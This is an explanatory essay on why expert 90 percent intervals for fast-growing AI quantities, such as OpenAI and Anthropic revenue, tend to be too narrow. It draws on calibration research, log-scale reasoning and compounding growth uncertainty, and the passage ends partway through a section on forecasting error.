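# Overconfident ranges in expert forecasts of AI quantities that span orders of magnitude

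## What a 90 percent interval claims, and what an order of magnitude is

Forecasters often state an uncertain number as a range with a probability attached. FutureSearch's *OpenAI Revenue, Losses, and Profitability in 2026* (2025), for example, put OpenAI's annualized revenue (recent revenue extrapolated to a full year) at $39 billion in mid-2027, with an 80 percent chance of a figure between $11 billion and $70 billion. Psychologists have repeatedly found that people make such ranges too narrow, so the true value falls outside them far more often than the stated probability allows. This error matters to anyone who plans around AI forecasts, because some of the quantities being forecast can grow tenfold within a few years.

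The numbers in a forecast like this one are fractiles, also called percentiles or quantiles. A fractile is the value below which the forecaster puts a stated share of probability. Here the 10th fractile is $11 billion, the 50th, or median, is $39 billion, and the 90th is $70 billion. A 90 percent interval normally runs from the 5th fractile to the 95th and leaves one chance in twenty at each end, so a consistent forecaster has to make it wider than an 80 percent interval for the same quantity.

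A single outcome can rarely show whether a range was good. By the end of September 2026, OpenAI's annualized revenue was already near $50 billion, and in November FutureSearch's *OpenAI Revenue, Losses, and IPO Valuation* raised the median forecast for mid-2027 to $95 billion, with an 80 percent interval of $64 billion to $145 billion. If the newer forecast is right, the 2025 range has roughly a one-in-six chance of containing the outcome. Even a miss would not show that the 2025 forecast was bad, because it gave a one-in-ten chance of a figure above $70 billion.

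If a forecaster gives a hundred 90 percent intervals, about ninety should contain the true value. The share that do is the hit rate. A small sample is a poor measure of a forecaster's hit rate. A forecaster whose true hit rate is 90 percent will still get eight or fewer out of ten about a quarter of the time, and seven or fewer about 7 percent of the time. These figures assume that the questions are unrelated. AI revenue, spending and computing tend to rise together, so ten questions about them are a weaker test than ten questions about ten different subjects.

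Judging whether an interval contains the true value also requires agreement on that value, which can be hard to reach for company revenue. You and Bye (2026) point out in *An update on AI's most important number* that OpenAI books only its own share of sales made through cloud companies, while its rival Anthropic books the full price. When the research organisation Epoch AI modelled the two companies' past revenues, it put a 90 percent interval of plus or minus 30 percent around the reported figures. Unless survey organisers fix the accounting basis and the source in advance, they may be unable to tell whether a narrow interval contains the true value.

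### Three things called overconfidence

"Overconfidence" covers more than narrow ranges. *The Trouble With Overconfidence* (Moore and Healy, 2008) separates three meanings that earlier research had often treated as one, and illustrates each with a quiz. Overestimation is thinking you performed better than you did, as when a student believes she got five of ten answers right but got three. Overplacement is ranking yourself too high relative to others, as when a student guesses that her score is the best in the class but half the class did better. Overprecision is stating more certainty about a value than your accuracy justifies. Suppose a hundred students are each at least 90 percent sure that they scored below five, and twenty of them in fact scored above five. As a group, these students were overprecise even though they expected low marks.

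The distinction matters because the three kinds of overconfidence do not always occur together. Moore and Healy found that on hard tasks, people overestimate their own scores but believe they did worse than others, and on easy tasks both errors reverse. Overprecision is more persistent. In the studies they reviewed, different ways of asking changed how much overprecision researchers measured but never led people to give ranges that were too wide. So choosing experts who are modest about their standing in the field does not protect against intervals that are much too narrow.

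Only some studies of overconfidence apply to interval forecasts. In many experiments, people say how sure they are of a single answer, such as whether absinthe is a liqueur or a precious stone. With only two options, these experiments cannot separate being too sure of an answer from overestimating one's score. Asking for a range, such as a 90 percent interval for the length of the Nile, measures overprecision more directly. In such studies, the intervals have contained the true value less than half the time.

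### Too narrow, or in the wrong place

An interval can miss the true value because it is too narrow or because it is in the wrong place. Suppose a forecaster gives the same 90 percent interval, $70 million to $140 million, for next year's revenue at each of four start-ups.

In one version of events, the four earn $50 million, $80 million, $120 million and $200 million. The lowest falls below the range and the highest falls above it. The forecaster had the middle about right but needed a wider range. A range of $50 million to $200 million would have included all four.

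In another version they earn $150 million, $180 million, $220 million and $260 million. Now every interval is too low. Doubling both ends gives $140 million to $280 million, which contains all four outcomes, and the upper end is still twice the lower one. Moving the interval this way corrects what was a location error. Raising only the upper end to $260 million would also have captured all four outcomes, but the range would have been wider, with no outcomes between $70 million and $150 million.

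A misplaced centre and an interval that is too narrow are harder to separate than this arithmetic suggests. A forecaster who might have the centre wrong should widen the interval to allow for that, so a run of misses on one side is also a sign of overconfidence. And when many people answer the same question, their misses are hardly independent. Epoch AI, reviewing a survey about AI progress in 2025, reported a median forecast of $16 billion for the combined annualized revenue of three AI companies. The outcome was $30.4 billion, and of the 111 intervals given at 80 percent confidence, only 57.7 percent contained it. A shared error about the centre could produce that figure even among people whose intervals are usually wide enough.

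### Orders of magnitude and the log scale

An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, so a range from 1 to 1,000 spans three orders of magnitude. You and Bye put the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at $2.1 billion at the start of 2024, $6.5 billion at the start of 2025, $30 billion at the start of 2026 and $105 billion in August 2026. That is a fiftyfold rise, or about 1.7 orders of magnitude, in less than three years.

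On an ordinary scale, with one millimetre for each billion dollars, the first of those points is 2 millimetres high and the last is 105, and the tripling during 2024 is barely visible. A log scale gives equal length to equal ratios, so 1 to 10 takes up as much room as 10 to 100, and the three rises, by factors of 3.1, 4.6 and 3.5, become steps of similar length. People do not find this scale natural. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Benjamin Todd (2026) writes that past forecasts of AI test scores were too low partly because people did not appreciate that a rise from 2 to 4 percent is the same size of step on a log scale as a rise from 10 to 20 percent.

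The lognormal distribution applies the same idea to probability. A positive quantity has this distribution when its logarithm follows the normal bell curve. Suppose a forecaster gives a median of 100 and a 90 percent interval of 10 to 1,000. The base-ten logarithms of 10, 100 and 1,000 are 1, 2 and 3, so the bell curve is centred on 2 and the interval extends one unit to either side. The forecaster thinks the result is as likely to be more than ten times the median as less than a tenth of it. An ordinary bell curve with the same median and upper end would need a lower end of minus 800, which is impossible for revenue. On the ordinary scale, the lognormal curve has a long tail of high values, which raises its average in this example to about 270.

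Of FutureSearch's two forecasts for OpenAI, one is nearly symmetrical in dollars and the other in ratios. In the forecast from May 2025, the lower end is $28 billion below the median and the upper end $31 billion above it, but in ratios the lower end is a factor of 3.5 below the median and the upper end only a factor of 1.8 above it. The forecast from November 2026 is close to lognormal. Its ends lie a factor of about 1.5 below and above the median. The 25th and 75th percentiles, which FutureSearch's *What will OpenAI's annualized run-rate revenue (ARR) be* gives as $78 billion and $116.5 billion, lie a factor of about 1.2 to either side.

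A reader who knows the shape of a distribution can convert one kind of interval into another. Published ranges for AI revenue seldom cover 90 percent. The forecasting site Metaculus displays the middle 50 percent, as in *What will be the sum of OpenAI, Anthropic, and xAI's publicly reported* (2024), which combined the views of seven people. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who forecasts AI progress, gave 20th and 80th percentiles for December 2026 on the blog Planned Obsolescence, a 60 percent interval around a median of $110 billion. If the distribution is lognormal, the ends of a 90 percent interval are 1.28 times as far from the median on a log scale as the ends of an 80 percent interval, 1.95 times as far as those of a 60 percent interval, and 2.44 times as far as those of a 50 percent interval.

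| Forecast of annualized revenue | Probability inside | Range | Upper end ÷ lower end | Same ratio for a 90 percent interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus: three companies, end of 2025 | 50% | $8.7bn to $29.8bn | 3.4 | about 20 |
| Cotra, Planned Obsolescence: three companies, December 2026 | 60% | $60bn to $300bn | 5 | about 23 |
| FutureSearch, May 2025: OpenAI, mid-2027 | 80% | $11bn to $70bn | 6.4 | about 11 |
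| FutureSearch, November 2026: OpenAI, mid-2027 | 80% | $64bn to $145bn | 2.3 | about 2.8 |

The conversions are rough for Cotra's range and the 2025 FutureSearch range because neither is symmetrical in ratios. FutureSearch called its 2025 range "extraordinarily wide", and as published it is the widest of the four. But when all four are converted to 90 percent intervals, the ratio of the upper end to the lower end is about twice as large for Cotra's range as for FutureSearch's 2025 range, even though Cotra was forecasting about one year ahead and FutureSearch two.

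### What "unbounded" means

None of these quantities can go below zero, and most have no practical ceiling. Training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, depends on chips, electricity and money, and neither it nor spending has a fixed maximum. Revenue is limited in principle by the size of the economy that pays it. An estimate cited by You and Bye puts the whole generative AI market at nearly $200 billion a year, around one-thousandth of the world economy. They calculate, "very naively", that if AI revenue tripled every year, it would take about six years to reach the size of today's world economy. That limit is too far off to help set the upper end of an interval for a forecast one or two years ahead.

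AI's share of gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything an economy produces in a year, cannot exceed 100 percent, but it can still grow by orders of magnitude. A rise from 0.1 percent to 10 percent is two orders of magnitude, the same distance on a log scale as revenue growing from $1 billion to $100 billion. The log scale is a poor guide at high shares, since a share of 60 percent cannot double. A forecaster who thinks in multiples therefore has to check that the upper end of the range is not above 100 percent.

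### Reliable and informative

When a quantity has no obvious upper limit, a forecaster can always make an interval safer by widening it. An interval from zero to infinity will contain OpenAI's revenue in any year, but it is useless to somebody deciding how many data centres to build. Nobody can detect this from hit rates alone, because a forecaster could answer nine questions with zero to infinity, miss the tenth with an interval one dollar wide, and have a hit rate of 90 percent without providing any information.

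A useful interval must be reliable, meaning that its stated probability matches the hit rate over many questions, and as narrow as the forecaster's knowledge permits. FutureSearch's 2025 range shows how a wide interval can be less useful even when it honestly reflects the forecaster's uncertainty. At its lower end, OpenAI's revenue peaks in 2026 and then declines, while at its upper end, autonomous AI agents are replacing human workers. A planner would prepare quite differently for those two futures. The range from November 2026 is far narrower in ratio, which may be justified because the forecaster had eighteen more months of revenue figures and less than eight months left to predict. To reward narrowing that is based on evidence without rewarding false confidence, survey organisers can use an interval score, a penalty equal to the interval's width plus an added amount if the interval misses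 the true value.

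## How often experts' intervals miss, and why

In a much-cited early study, published in 1982, Marc Alpert and Howard Raiffa showed that people make their intervals too narrow. They asked people for 98 percent intervals on numerical facts. The intervals contained the true value only 57.4 percent of the time, so they missed about twenty times as often as the expected 2 percent. Alpert and Raiffa ended up pleading with their subjects: "For heaven's sake, Spread Those Extreme Fractiles!" (quoted in Soll, Palley and colleagues, 2023, *Overconfidence in Probability Distributions*).

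Later researchers have mostly asked for 90 percent intervals. McKenzie, Liersch and Yaniv (2008) reviewed this work in *Overconfidence in interval estimates* and put the typical hit rate between 30 and 60 percent. Many of the studies asked undergraduates trivia questions, such as the gestation period of an Asian elephant, and people might do better on subjects they know. But ignorance is a weak excuse for missing, because someone who knows nothing about elephants can still give a wide range, such as one month to five years.

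Professionals answering questions about their own fields usually do little better. Russo and Schoemaker (1992) collected 90 and 95 percent intervals from people in advertising, petroleum and money management, among others, and found that the intervals contained the correct answer 40 to 60 percent of the time. Önkal and colleagues (2003) had professionals and amateurs predict exchange rates a day and a week ahead. The professionals were better at predicting which way a rate would move, but both groups' 90 percent intervals contained the outcome only 40 to 56 percent of the time.

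In 1976 Hynes and Vanmarcke asked seven internationally known geotechnical engineers to estimate how high an embankment could rise before its clay foundation failed, and to give an interval with a 50 percent chance of containing the answer. None of the seven intervals contained it. If each interval really had a 50 percent chance and the engineers' errors were unrelated, all seven would miss once in 128 times. But the engineers may have shared a mistake about the clay, since they were all answering the same question.

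Auditors did well in one study. Tomassini and colleagues (1982) found that their 98 percent intervals for account balances contained the true figure 93 percent of the time, and that their 50 and 80 percent intervals were, if anything, too wide. The auditors had first received detailed training in probability and had a chance to revise their answers, so their good results may not be due to their expertise in auditing.

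### Experts and novices compared

To test the effect of expertise, McKenzie and colleagues gave the same forty questions to 92 students at the University of California, San Diego, and 43 information technology (IT) professionals. Half the questions were about the university and half were about the IT industry, so each group was expert on one half and novice on the other. Differences in age or education between the groups therefore cannot be mistaken for an effect of expertise.

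Half of the answers were percentages, such as the share of students who came from San Diego. For these, experts' 90 percent intervals contained the correct answer 44 percent of the time and novices' 41 percent, a difference small enough to be chance. The rates were similar because experts' intervals had midpoints closer to the correct answer but were also narrower, and the two effects roughly cancelled out.

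The other answers were quantities without an upper limit, such as IBM's revenue. Experts did modestly better on these, with a hit rate of 43 percent against the novices' 36 percent. Their intervals were again better centred but no narrower. McKenzie and colleagues suspect this was because some of the numbers were so large. The true answers to the IT quantity questions averaged more than 27 billion, against about 12,000 for the university ones, and the students may have struggled to make their intervals wide enough for such large figures.

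People who consult experts tend to overestimate how often the experts' intervals contain the true value. McKenzie and colleagues showed the percentage questions to another 136 students and asked them to predict the results. The students expected hit rates of about 75 percent for experts and 48 percent for novices. Their estimate for novices was nearly right, but their estimate for experts was far too high. They correctly predicted that experts' intervals would be narrower and better centred. An organiser who recruits specialists for a survey can therefore reasonably hope for more informative intervals, but has little reason to expect them to contain the true value more often.

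The experts in this experiment knew their subject but did not make such estimates regularly, and practice might matter more than knowledge. The currency professionals did have practice, but their hit rates were no better than the amateurs'. The evidence that expertise increases overconfidence is weaker. Yates and colleagues (1991) found graduate students of finance more overconfident about share prices than undergraduates, but the students assigned probabilities to six fixed ranges instead of giving their own intervals.

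### Expert panels and finance executives

The largest collection of experts' intervals comes from commissioned risk studies. *TU Delft Expert Judgment Data Base* (Cooke and Goossens, 2008) describes 45 panels of experts who worked under contract for organisations that needed the estimates. Nearly all the panels answered seed questions, which come from the experts' own field and have answers the organisers know or will soon know. In *A study of expert overconfidence*, Lin and Bier (2008) analysed roughly five thousand 90 percent intervals from this collection and found that overconfidence differed significantly across studies, experts and questions.

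An organiser can use seed questions to find the better experts if some are consistently better than others. But if results vary mainly between questions, an expert who did well on the seed questions may do badly on the ones that count. Lin and Wang (2008), in *Expert Overconfidence in Probability Interval Estimations*, found that results varied less between experts than between questions, and less than they varied by chance. They concluded that screening experts with seed questions may achieve little.

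Figures from 33 later panels seem to show the opposite. In *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, Colson and Cooke (2017) score each expert by roughly the probability that someone whose stated probabilities were correct would do as badly. In 7 of the 33 panels, even the best expert scored below 5 percent, which fails a conventional test of accuracy. The best expert's score in a panel was typically 890,000 times the worst expert's.

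That ratio exaggerates the difference in skill. A simplified score, which counts only misses on ten unrelated 90 percent intervals, is the chance that a perfectly calibrated person would miss at least as many as the expert did. One miss scores about 65 percent and seven misses score about nine in a million, so six extra misses change the score by a factor of about 70,000. If ten experts were equally overconfident, each with a true hit rate of 50 percent, the best of them would probably get seven or eight hits and the worst two or three by luck alone. Their scores would then differ by a factor of between several thousand and several hundred thousand. Some of the experts on these panels probably were better than others, but a gap between the best and worst scores in a small group is weak evidence of that.

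*Managerial Miscalibration* (Ben-David, Graham and Harvey, 2013) reports a survey of senior financial officers at American companies, conducted every quarter from June 2001 to March 2011. Each respondent gave an expected return on the S&P 500 over the next year, along with 10th and 90th percentiles, which form an 80 percent interval. Across 13,346 forecasts, the intervals contained the actual return 36.3 percent of the time. Even in the calmest quarters, they contained it only 59 percent of the time.

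The number of forecasts makes this evidence look stronger than it is. Everyone who answered in the same quarter was predicting the same return, and the one-year periods overlapped, so the decade contains only about ten separate outcomes, including the 2008 crash. A few extreme years could lower the hit rate of even sensible forecasters.

Comparing the intervals' widths with the spread of past returns is a check that depends less on luck. The executives' intervals were 14.5 percentage points wide on average, while the middle 80 percent of past one-year returns covered 42.2 points. Only 3.4 percent of the executives gave intervals wider than that. If returns follow a bell curve with that spread, an interval 14.5 points wide would hold only about 34 percent of them, even if it were perfectly centred. Narrowness alone could therefore produce the observed hit rate.

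*The Persistence of Miscalibration* (Boutros, Ben-David and colleagues, 2020) supports this reading with a longer run of the same survey. It examined 14,800 forecasts over twelve years and found no systematic bias in the expected returns, but the intervals were far too narrow. Executives widened their intervals after a miss. Ben-David and colleagues also found that executives who were overprecise about the stock market were overprecise about their own companies' projects.

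### Anchoring and informativeness

Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman suggested in 1974 that people start with a best guess and adjust outward from it too little, which is called anchoring. A forecaster who expects a company to earn $40 billion might consider $35 billion and $45 billion, find both easy to imagine, move a little further out and stop at the first figures that seem doubtful. If anchoring makes intervals narrow, drawing people's attention to a central value before they think about the ends should make the intervals even narrower.

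Soll and colleagues ran an experiment that bears on anchoring, though they designed it for another purpose. They told about half of their 594 participants the true median of each distribution, such as the median household income in Cleveland. Those participants spread their probability about as widely as everyone else. The experiment is an imperfect test of anchoring because the median was not the participants' own guess. Participants also assigned probabilities to ready-made ranges, and anchoring might affect only people who have to name the ends of a range themselves.

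Ilan Yaniv and Dean Foster offered a different account in the 1990s. They proposed that people want an interval to be informative as well as correct, and so give up some reliability for a narrower range. McKenzie and colleagues illustrate the idea with a house that sells for $525,000. One person had estimated $480,000 to $520,000 and another $200,000 to $800,000. Only the second interval contains the price, but many people would call the first the better estimate, and it would have been more useful to someone deciding what to bid.

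Feedback encourages this habit. Advisers hear immediately when their intervals are too wide, but they may never learn that their intervals are unreliable, because outcomes can take years to arrive and judging reliability takes many of them. If Yaniv and Foster are right, better-informed people should use their knowledge to narrow their intervals and leave their hit rates about the same. McKenzie and colleagues found this pattern for percentages, but for unbounded quantities, experts gained a few points in hit rate and did not narrow their intervals.

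### Treating a few remembered cases as the whole range

Peter Juslin, Anders Winman and Patrik Hansson have argued that intervals would be too narrow even if people had no wish to be informative and made no error in recalling or using what they know. *Naïve Sampling and Format Dependence in Subjective Probability Calibration* (Hansson, Juslin and Winman, 2003) illustrates their naive sampling model with someone giving an interval for the population of Burma. They remember that Burma is in Asia, recall the populations of a few other Asian countries, and use the spread of those figures as the spread of plausible answers. They describe their small sample accurately but wrongly assume that the full set of countries looks just like it.

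A small sample usually has a smaller spread than the group it comes from, because it will probably leave out the rare extreme cases. Its centre is also likely to differ from the group's. Hansson and colleagues calculated how these two errors affect 50 percent intervals built from four cases. If the centre were correct, the intervals would contain 39 percent of the values in the full group. With errors in the centre included, they would contain 34 percent.

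For an interval that runs from the lowest remembered case to the highest, the hit rate follows from a short argument. Suppose there are n remembered cases and one new case, all drawn from the same source, with no ties. Nothing marks out the new case in advance, so it is equally likely to take any of the n + 1 places when all the values are put in order. It has a chance of 1/(n + 1) of being the lowest and the same chance of being the highest. In every other position it lies inside the range of the remembered cases. The chance of that is

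1 − 2/(n + 1) = (n − 1)/(n + 1).

| Comparable cases remembered | Chance that their range contains the next case |
|---|---|
| 2 | 33% |
| 3 | 50% |
| 4 | 60% |
| 5 | 67% |
| 9 | 80% |
| 19 | 90% |
| 39 | 95% |

With four cases, then, the range from lowest to highest is a 60 percent interval, and reaching 90 percent takes nineteen cases. When Hansson and colleagues simulated the model on the populations of 188 countries, the supposedly certain intervals built from three cases contained about half of the true values, as the formula predicts. Trimming the range a little to allow for a 10 percent chance of being wrong lowers the hit rate. If values are evenly spread, trimming in proportion lowers it from 60 to 54 percent for four cases, which is close to what many studies of 90 percent intervals have found.

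The argument uses only the order of the values, which is the same on an ordinary scale and a log scale, so it works for any shape of distribution and applies equally to heights and company revenues. It does require the new case to come from the same source as the old ones, and this is its weak point for AI quantities. OpenAI and Anthropic's combined revenue grew by a factor of 3.1 in 2024 and 4.6 in 2025. A forecaster who used those two figures as the range for 2026 would have had a one-in-three chance of being right if the three years were comparable, and in such a young industry they may not be. Nobody has nineteen comparable years of AI revenue, so a forecaster who wants that many cases has to include other fast-growing companies or earlier technologies, which resemble AI less closely.

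The model may also explain why knowledge improves hit rates so little. In *Probability Intervals and Sample Constraints* (2004), Hansson, Juslin and Winman taught 26 people the invented incomes of 136 companies. Half went through the list four times and half twice. The group with more training made more correct point estimates, but their intervals were no better calibrated, and the model fitted both groups best with a sample size of five remembered cases. Perhaps people can hold only a few examples in mind, however many they have learned. If so, an expert who draws those few from a better-chosen set would give a narrower and better-centred interval with the same hit rate, which is the pattern McKenzie and colleagues found for percentages.

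Lindskog, Winman and Juslin (2013) found further support in four experiments on point estimates. Participants sometimes guessed values that they had shown they knew were the least likely. This is easier to explain if people rely on a few examples that happen to come to mind than if they use everything they know about the distribution.

Small samples may explain much of the intervals' narrowness, but something else is probably adding to it. The model did not predict the difference in width between the two groups' intervals in the 2004 experiment. Hansson and colleagues also report that 100 percent intervals often contain only about 40 percent of true values. By the formula, that would mean people were relying on between two and three cases, fewer than the five that fitted the training experiment.

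The model does correctly predict that people are less overconfident when they judge a given interval than when they produce their own, which anchoring does not obviously predict. When someone checks a given interval against a few newly recalled cases, the share that falls inside is a nearly unbiased estimate of the probability that the interval contains the true value. Hansson and colleagues found the predicted difference in an experiment with forty students.

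### When people know the odds

Intervals are sometimes too wide. For *The Fake News Effect*, Thaler (2022) asked about a thousand Americans for 50 percent intervals, with money at stake. When the quantity was a random number between 0 and 100, with every value equally likely, their intervals contained it 54.6 percent of the time. Those intervals were therefore slightly too wide, as were the ones for other politically neutral questions. Intervals contained the true answer 46.6 percent of the time for politically charged facts such as crime rates, and 42.0 percent of the time for the participants' own performance. On the political questions, the rate was 44.2 percent for strong supporters of a party and 48.8 percent for moderates. Thaler attributes the shortfall to motivated reasoning, in which people bend evidence towards answers they want to be true.

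The random number is a special case, because any interval fifty numbers wide has a 50 percent chance of containing it, wherever the interval lies between 0 and 100. The results for the other neutral questions are harder to explain with the naive sampling model, which predicts that 50 percent intervals based on a handful of cases should contain well under half of the true values. People may also find it easier to give good 50 percent intervals than good 90 percent ones. The ranges people use in ordinary conversation may be right about half the time, and someone who gives such a range whatever the stated probability will look well calibrated at 50 percent and badly overconfident at 90.

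In *Wide of the mark*, Moore, Carter and Yang (2015) asked people about chance processes with known odds, including a Galton board, a device in which a ball bounces down through rows of pegs and lands in one of several bins. People's intervals held the outcome less often than they should have, as in decades of earlier research, even though the same people believed that the results were more spread out than they really were.

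Soll and colleagues explain how both findings can be true. Outcomes vary, and the forecaster does not know exactly how they vary. A good interval has to cover both kinds of uncertainty, so it must be wider than the real spread of outcomes. The people in Moore, Carter and Yang's experiments gave intervals somewhat wider than the real spread, but not wide enough to make up for their own mistakes about it.

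A calculation with bell curves shows how much this can lower the hit rate. Suppose a forecaster knows the spread of outcomes exactly and draws an interval that would capture 90 percent of them if its centre were right. If the forecaster's typical error about the centre is as large as the spread, the hit rate falls to about 75 percent, and if the error is twice as large, it falls to 54 percent.

Soll and colleagues tested whether people make this mistake by asking about a randomly chosen person, home or day in an American city. Participants divided probability among ranges of commuting time, income, house price, education or temperature, and the researchers compared their answers with the real distributions. On average, the participants' probabilities were almost as spread out as the real outcomes. But their confidence exceeded their accuracy by about ten percentage points, because they had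 made no allowance for their own ignorance. Participants who knew the true median had less uncertainty to allow for and were more accurate, but they used about the same spread as the others. People seem to have a fair idea of how much the world varies, but don't seem to realize that their own uncertainty should widen their answers further.

Don Moore has since proposed a more general theory. In *Overprecision is a property of thinking systems* (2022), he argues that people are overprecise because they neglect the many ways they could be wrong. A forecast of an AI company's revenue might fail because of a price war, a chip shortage, a popular new product or a change in accounting, and a forecaster who overlooks two of these won't widen the interval to allow for them. The theory fits the contrast between random numbers and real-world facts, since someone who knows exactly how a number will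 be drawn has nothing to overlook. It is harder to refute than the naive sampling model because it doesn't predict a specific width for intervals, and after any miss one can point to a possibility the forecaster left out. A fairer test is whether people widen their intervals when they have to think of ways they could be wrong.

### Are people answering a different question?

In *The case for overconfidence is overstated*, the philosophers Kevin Dorst and Matthew Mandelkern accept that hit rates are low but doubt that this shows people are overconfident. They build on Yaniv and Foster's idea. Suppose Joe has a 45 percent chance of winning an election, Don 35 percent and Ron 20 percent. Asked who will win, most people would say "Joe", although he will probably lose. They are guessing, without claiming to be sure, and a good guess balances the chance of being right against how many possibilities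 it rules out.

Dorst and Mandelkern think that people treat a request for a 90 percent interval as a request for a guess of this kind, since the technical phrase means little to them. They simulated people who had perfectly calibrated beliefs but answered with guesses. Even when these people valued informativeness only modestly, their hit rates fell far below 90 percent. Dorst and Mandelkern add that a genuine 90 percent interval would often be useless in conversation. They cite estimates that people would have to make their intervals 5 to 17 times as wide to reach the stated hit rate. Someone who expects about ten guests at a party would have to say "between 3 and 30".

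Two findings suggest that people's intervals do not reflect the probability they were asked for. In one experiment, people gave ten 90 percent intervals and then estimated, on average, that about six were correct, so they were less than 90 percent confident in them. In another, people asked for 99 percent intervals gave ranges hardly wider than those of other people asked for 75 percent intervals. Neither finding is conclusive. When Hansson and colleagues asked each participant for intervals at 50, 75 and 100 percent, the widths increased with the stated probability, so people do not always ignore it. The naive sampling model could also explain why people doubt their intervals afterwards, because someone who looks back at an interval may think of new cases that fall outside it.

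A stronger reply comes from experiments in which nobody has to draw an interval. Mannes and Moore, in *A Behavioral Demonstration of Overconfidence in Judgment* (2013), asked for single estimates and varied the penalty for guessing too high or too low. If the penalty for guessing too high is large, a person who is very unsure should lower the estimate a lot, and a person who is nearly certain should barely move it. People adjusted less than their actual knowledge warranted, as if they knew more than they did. Soll and colleagues gave people ready-made ranges and paid a bonus for accurate probabilities, and still found excess confidence of about ten points. A preference for informative answers may explain why people do so much worse with intervals than with other kinds of answer, but some overprecision remains without it.

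One reader of the post objected that people who understand what a 90 percent interval is, and have a reason to give a good one, are making a mistake if they give a guess. Dorst replied that most experiments don't give people such a reason, because they can game any reward based only on hit rates, and that he knew of no study that had solved this problem. An interval score solves it in principle, if the penalty for a miss is set so that forecasters do best by reporting their honest fractiles. Experts who understood such a score and had a real stake in it would have no reason to trade reliability for informativeness, so if their intervals were still too narrow, Dorst and Mandelkern's account would not explain why.

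Dorst has also questioned whether a low hit rate can ever show by itself that people are irrational, first in a 2020 draft, *Overconfidence in Overconfidence*, and then in *Being Rational and Being Wrong* (2023). Suppose an urn holds 60 double-headed coins and 40 double-tailed ones, and somebody draws one coin and tosses it a hundred times. Before the draw, a sensible person is 60 percent confident of heads on each toss, but the tosses will all land the same way, so that person is bound to look badly calibrated. Dorst concludes that researchers should first work out how a rational person would score on a given test, and then compare people's scores with that.

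The urn model fits surveys in which many experts forecast the same few quantities, or quantities that rise and fall together, but it fits the Delft collection poorly because that collection covers dozens of unrelated subjects. It also cannot explain why finance executives gave intervals about a third as wide as the range of past returns. The dispute over rationality matters less to people who have to use the intervals than to philosophers. A power company that plans for the upper end of a "90 percent" range will be short of capacity just as often whether the experts were overconfident or gave narrow ranges only to be helpful.

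## What changes when a quantity spans orders of magnitude

Most of the intervals discussed so far concerned quantities that stay within fairly narrow limits, such as exchange rates, percentages and yearly stock returns. An AI company's revenue could plausibly double or grow fiftyfold over the same few years. A simple argument suggests that this wider range should not make experts more overprecise, although one might expect it to. The argument also helps to identify the mistakes that could make them so.

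### Why a wide span need not lower the hit rate

Suppose an expert thinks a company's revenue has a 5 percent chance of being below $1 billion and a 5 percent chance of being above $100 billion. The base-ten logarithms of those figures are 9 and 11. Revenue is below $1 billion exactly when its logarithm is below 9, so the expert must also think the logarithm has a 5 percent chance of being below 9 and, by the same reasoning, a 5 percent chance of being above 11. The dollar interval and the logarithmic interval are therefore the same forecast, and any outcome falls inside both or outside both.

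This holds for any change of scale that keeps larger values larger. If g is such a change of scale, and the expert gives the quantity X a probability p of being no higher than q, then

P(g(X) ≤ g(q)) = P(X ≤ q) = p.

Stretching a quantity over more orders of magnitude moves the expert's fractiles and the outcome together, so an outcome inside the expert's range stays inside it. An expert whose probabilities do not contradict one another would have the same hit rate in dollars as in log dollars.

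Unlike fractiles, averages are not preserved when a quantity is converted to logarithms. If revenue is equally likely to be $1 billion or $100 billion, its average is $50.5 billion, but the average of its base-10 logarithms is 10, which corresponds to $10 billion. The argument therefore applies only to forecasts stated as fractiles.

The naive sampling model also predicts no effect of scale if people report the lowest and highest remembered cases unchanged, since it then depends only on the order of the cases. But scale can matter once people do arithmetic on the numbers. Suppose the lowest and highest cases are $1 billion and $100 billion, and a forecaster moves each end inward by 5 percent of the distance between them. On a log scale, this gives $1.3 billion to $79 billion. In dollars, it gives $6 billion to $95 billion, which raises the lower end sixfold and barely moves the upper one.

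### Adding where one should multiply

People often express uncertainty as an amount to add or subtract, as in "$40 billion, give or take $10 billion". This does little harm if the quantity might change by a quarter, but a lot if it might change tenfold. Suppose an expert's beliefs are accurate and follow a lognormal distribution with a median of 100. The expert places the 5th percentile correctly, then sets the upper end of the range the same distance above the median.

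| Correct 90 percent interval | Interval the expert gives | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|
| 80 to 125 | 80 to 120 | 86% |
| 50 to 200 | 50 to 150 | 78% |
| 10 to 1,000 | 10 to 190 | 63% |
| 1 to 10,000 | 1 to 199 | 55% |

All the extra misses are on the high side. The hit rate never falls below 45 percent, because the interval always covers the range from the 5th percentile to the median.

Starting from the upper end makes the interval too wide instead of too narrow. An expert who correctly puts the upper end at 1,000 and goes the same distance below the median gets a negative number. If the expert replaces that with zero, the interval will contain the true value 95 percent of the time, which is more often than it should. Adding and subtracting therefore makes intervals too narrow only if people judge the distance by the low end or by their experience of smaller changes. If an interval is symmetrical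 in dollars, as FutureSearch's 2025 range for OpenAI nearly was, either its upper or its lower end may be too low, and its shape alone does not show which.

### Carrying an uncertain growth rate forward

Forecasts of fast-growing quantities usually rest on a growth rate, and a small uncertainty about that rate compounds into a large uncertainty about the result. Suppose a company's revenue grows by the same factor every year, and an expert is 90 percent sure that the factor is between 2 and 4. The expert's range for revenue after one year is 2 to 4 times today's, so the upper end is twice the lower end. After five years the range is 32 (2⁵) to 1,024 (4⁵) times today's, and the upper end is 32 times the lower end.

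Now suppose that each year's growth is independent of the others and has a 90 percent chance of being between a factor of 2 and a factor of 4. Good and bad years partly cancel out, so if the logarithm of growth follows a bell curve, the five-year interval is √5, or about 2.24, times as long on a log scale as the one-year interval, instead of five times as long. The 90 percent interval for revenue after five years is then about 83 to 393 times today's revenue, with an upper end only about 4.7 times the lower end.

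| Years ahead | Upper end ÷ lower end if growth is the same every year | Upper end ÷ lower end if growth varies independently | Hit rate of an expert who wrongly assumes independent growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 90% |
| 2 | 4 | 2.7 | 76% |
| 5 | 32 | 4.7 | 54% |
| 10 | 1,024 | 9.0 | 40% |

The one-year intervals are identical, so an expert could have an excellent record on one-year forecasts and still be badly overprecise about five-year ones.

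Real quantities usually combine a trend that nobody knows exactly with random variation around it. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, worked out what this means for forecasts of technology costs. In their basic model, the logarithm of a cost changes by a fixed amount each year, plus random noise. A forecaster averages the last m yearly changes to estimate the fixed amount, then projects it τ years ahead. If K is the standard deviation of the noise, roughly its typical size, the expected squared error of the forecast is

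K² (τ + τ²/m).

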